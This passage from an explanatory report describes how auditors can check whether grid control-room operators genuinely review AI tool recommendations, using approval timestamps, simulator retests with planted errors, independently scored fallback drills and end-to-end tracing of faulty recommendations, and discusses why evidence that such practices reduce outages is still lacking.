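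The times in the log can reveal that an operator didn't wait for the separate study, even when the approval has the right name and reason beside it. The study of an urgent action takes four minutes, so an operator who approves the action sooner can't have seen the result. If 400 of 2,000 urgent approvals took less than four minutes, operators approved the action without the result in at least a fifth of cases. The auditors would then visit the control room during a busy shift before blaming anyone, since the log can't show whether the operators were careless or had two overloads to deal with.

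Retesting the catch rate takes less work than the original measurement, because the auditors only need to find out whether the claimed 90% is badly wrong. They choose 20 operators at random from the shift rota, including night staff, and give each a simulator session that contains one dangerous recommendation among sound ones. They decide in advance to reject the claim if 15 or fewer operators catch the dangerous recommendation. A workforce with a true catch rate of 90% would fail this test about 4% of the time, and one with a rate of 60% would fail about 95% of the time. The planted errors should include false switch positions, which operators caught least often in the earlier test.

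Under the company's rules, a control room loses the tool if its staff fail the fallback drill, so its managers have a reason to make the drill easy. If all 12 rooms have passed every drill, the auditors should look at the scenarios before accepting the results. Someone from another control room should score the drills.

Finally, the auditors trace a few recommendations from beginning to end. They choose one that operators rejected, one that engineers later found dangerous, and several at random. For the dangerous one, they check whether the inventory lists the version that produced it, whether the risk record includes that type of fault, and whether the owner heard about it. They also ask the other control rooms when they learned of the fault. This can uncover gaps between records that each look complete. For example, the project team may have recorded the fault and corrected the software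 without warning the operators still using the old version.

### Do these practices reduce errors or outages?

None of these sources links the seven practices to fewer errors or outages. Ofgem asked in its call for input which assurance practices most effectively support reliable outcomes, and which risks are hardest to link to real-world results.

Comparing companies' published error counts would be misleading, because companies with better records would look worse, at least initially. A company that checks every recommendation might report 88 dangerous ones a year, while one that checks none could truthfully report that it knows of none.

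Outages are harder to hide but too rare for a quick comparison between companies. Suppose good practice halves a company's rate of serious outages from one every ten years to one every 20. Over five years, 20 companies without the practice would have about ten outages in total, and 20 companies with it would have about five. If the practice had no effect, 15 outages would still split at least that favourably about 15% of the time. The companies that adopt good practice first may also have newer equipment and more staff, which would reduce outages anyway.

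The 2003 blackout is a good reason to monitor whether an alarm program is running, because investigators could trace the consequences of nobody doing so. It isn't evidence that an AI register or a customer notice prevents outages. Those may still be worth having, since a regulator can't ask about a system it doesn't know exists, but their effect on reliability is unknown.

Counting more frequent events would provide an answer sooner. Regulators could collect the number of recommendations that engineers checked, how many were dangerous, and how many of the dangerous ones operators approved. A company with twelve control rooms could introduce a new check in six of them first and compare the two groups over the same months. New York is well placed to gather such figures because its utilities must report every six months. But an inventory of AI systems doesn't provide these counts, so the commission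 would have to ask every utility for them, using the same definition of a dangerous recommendation.
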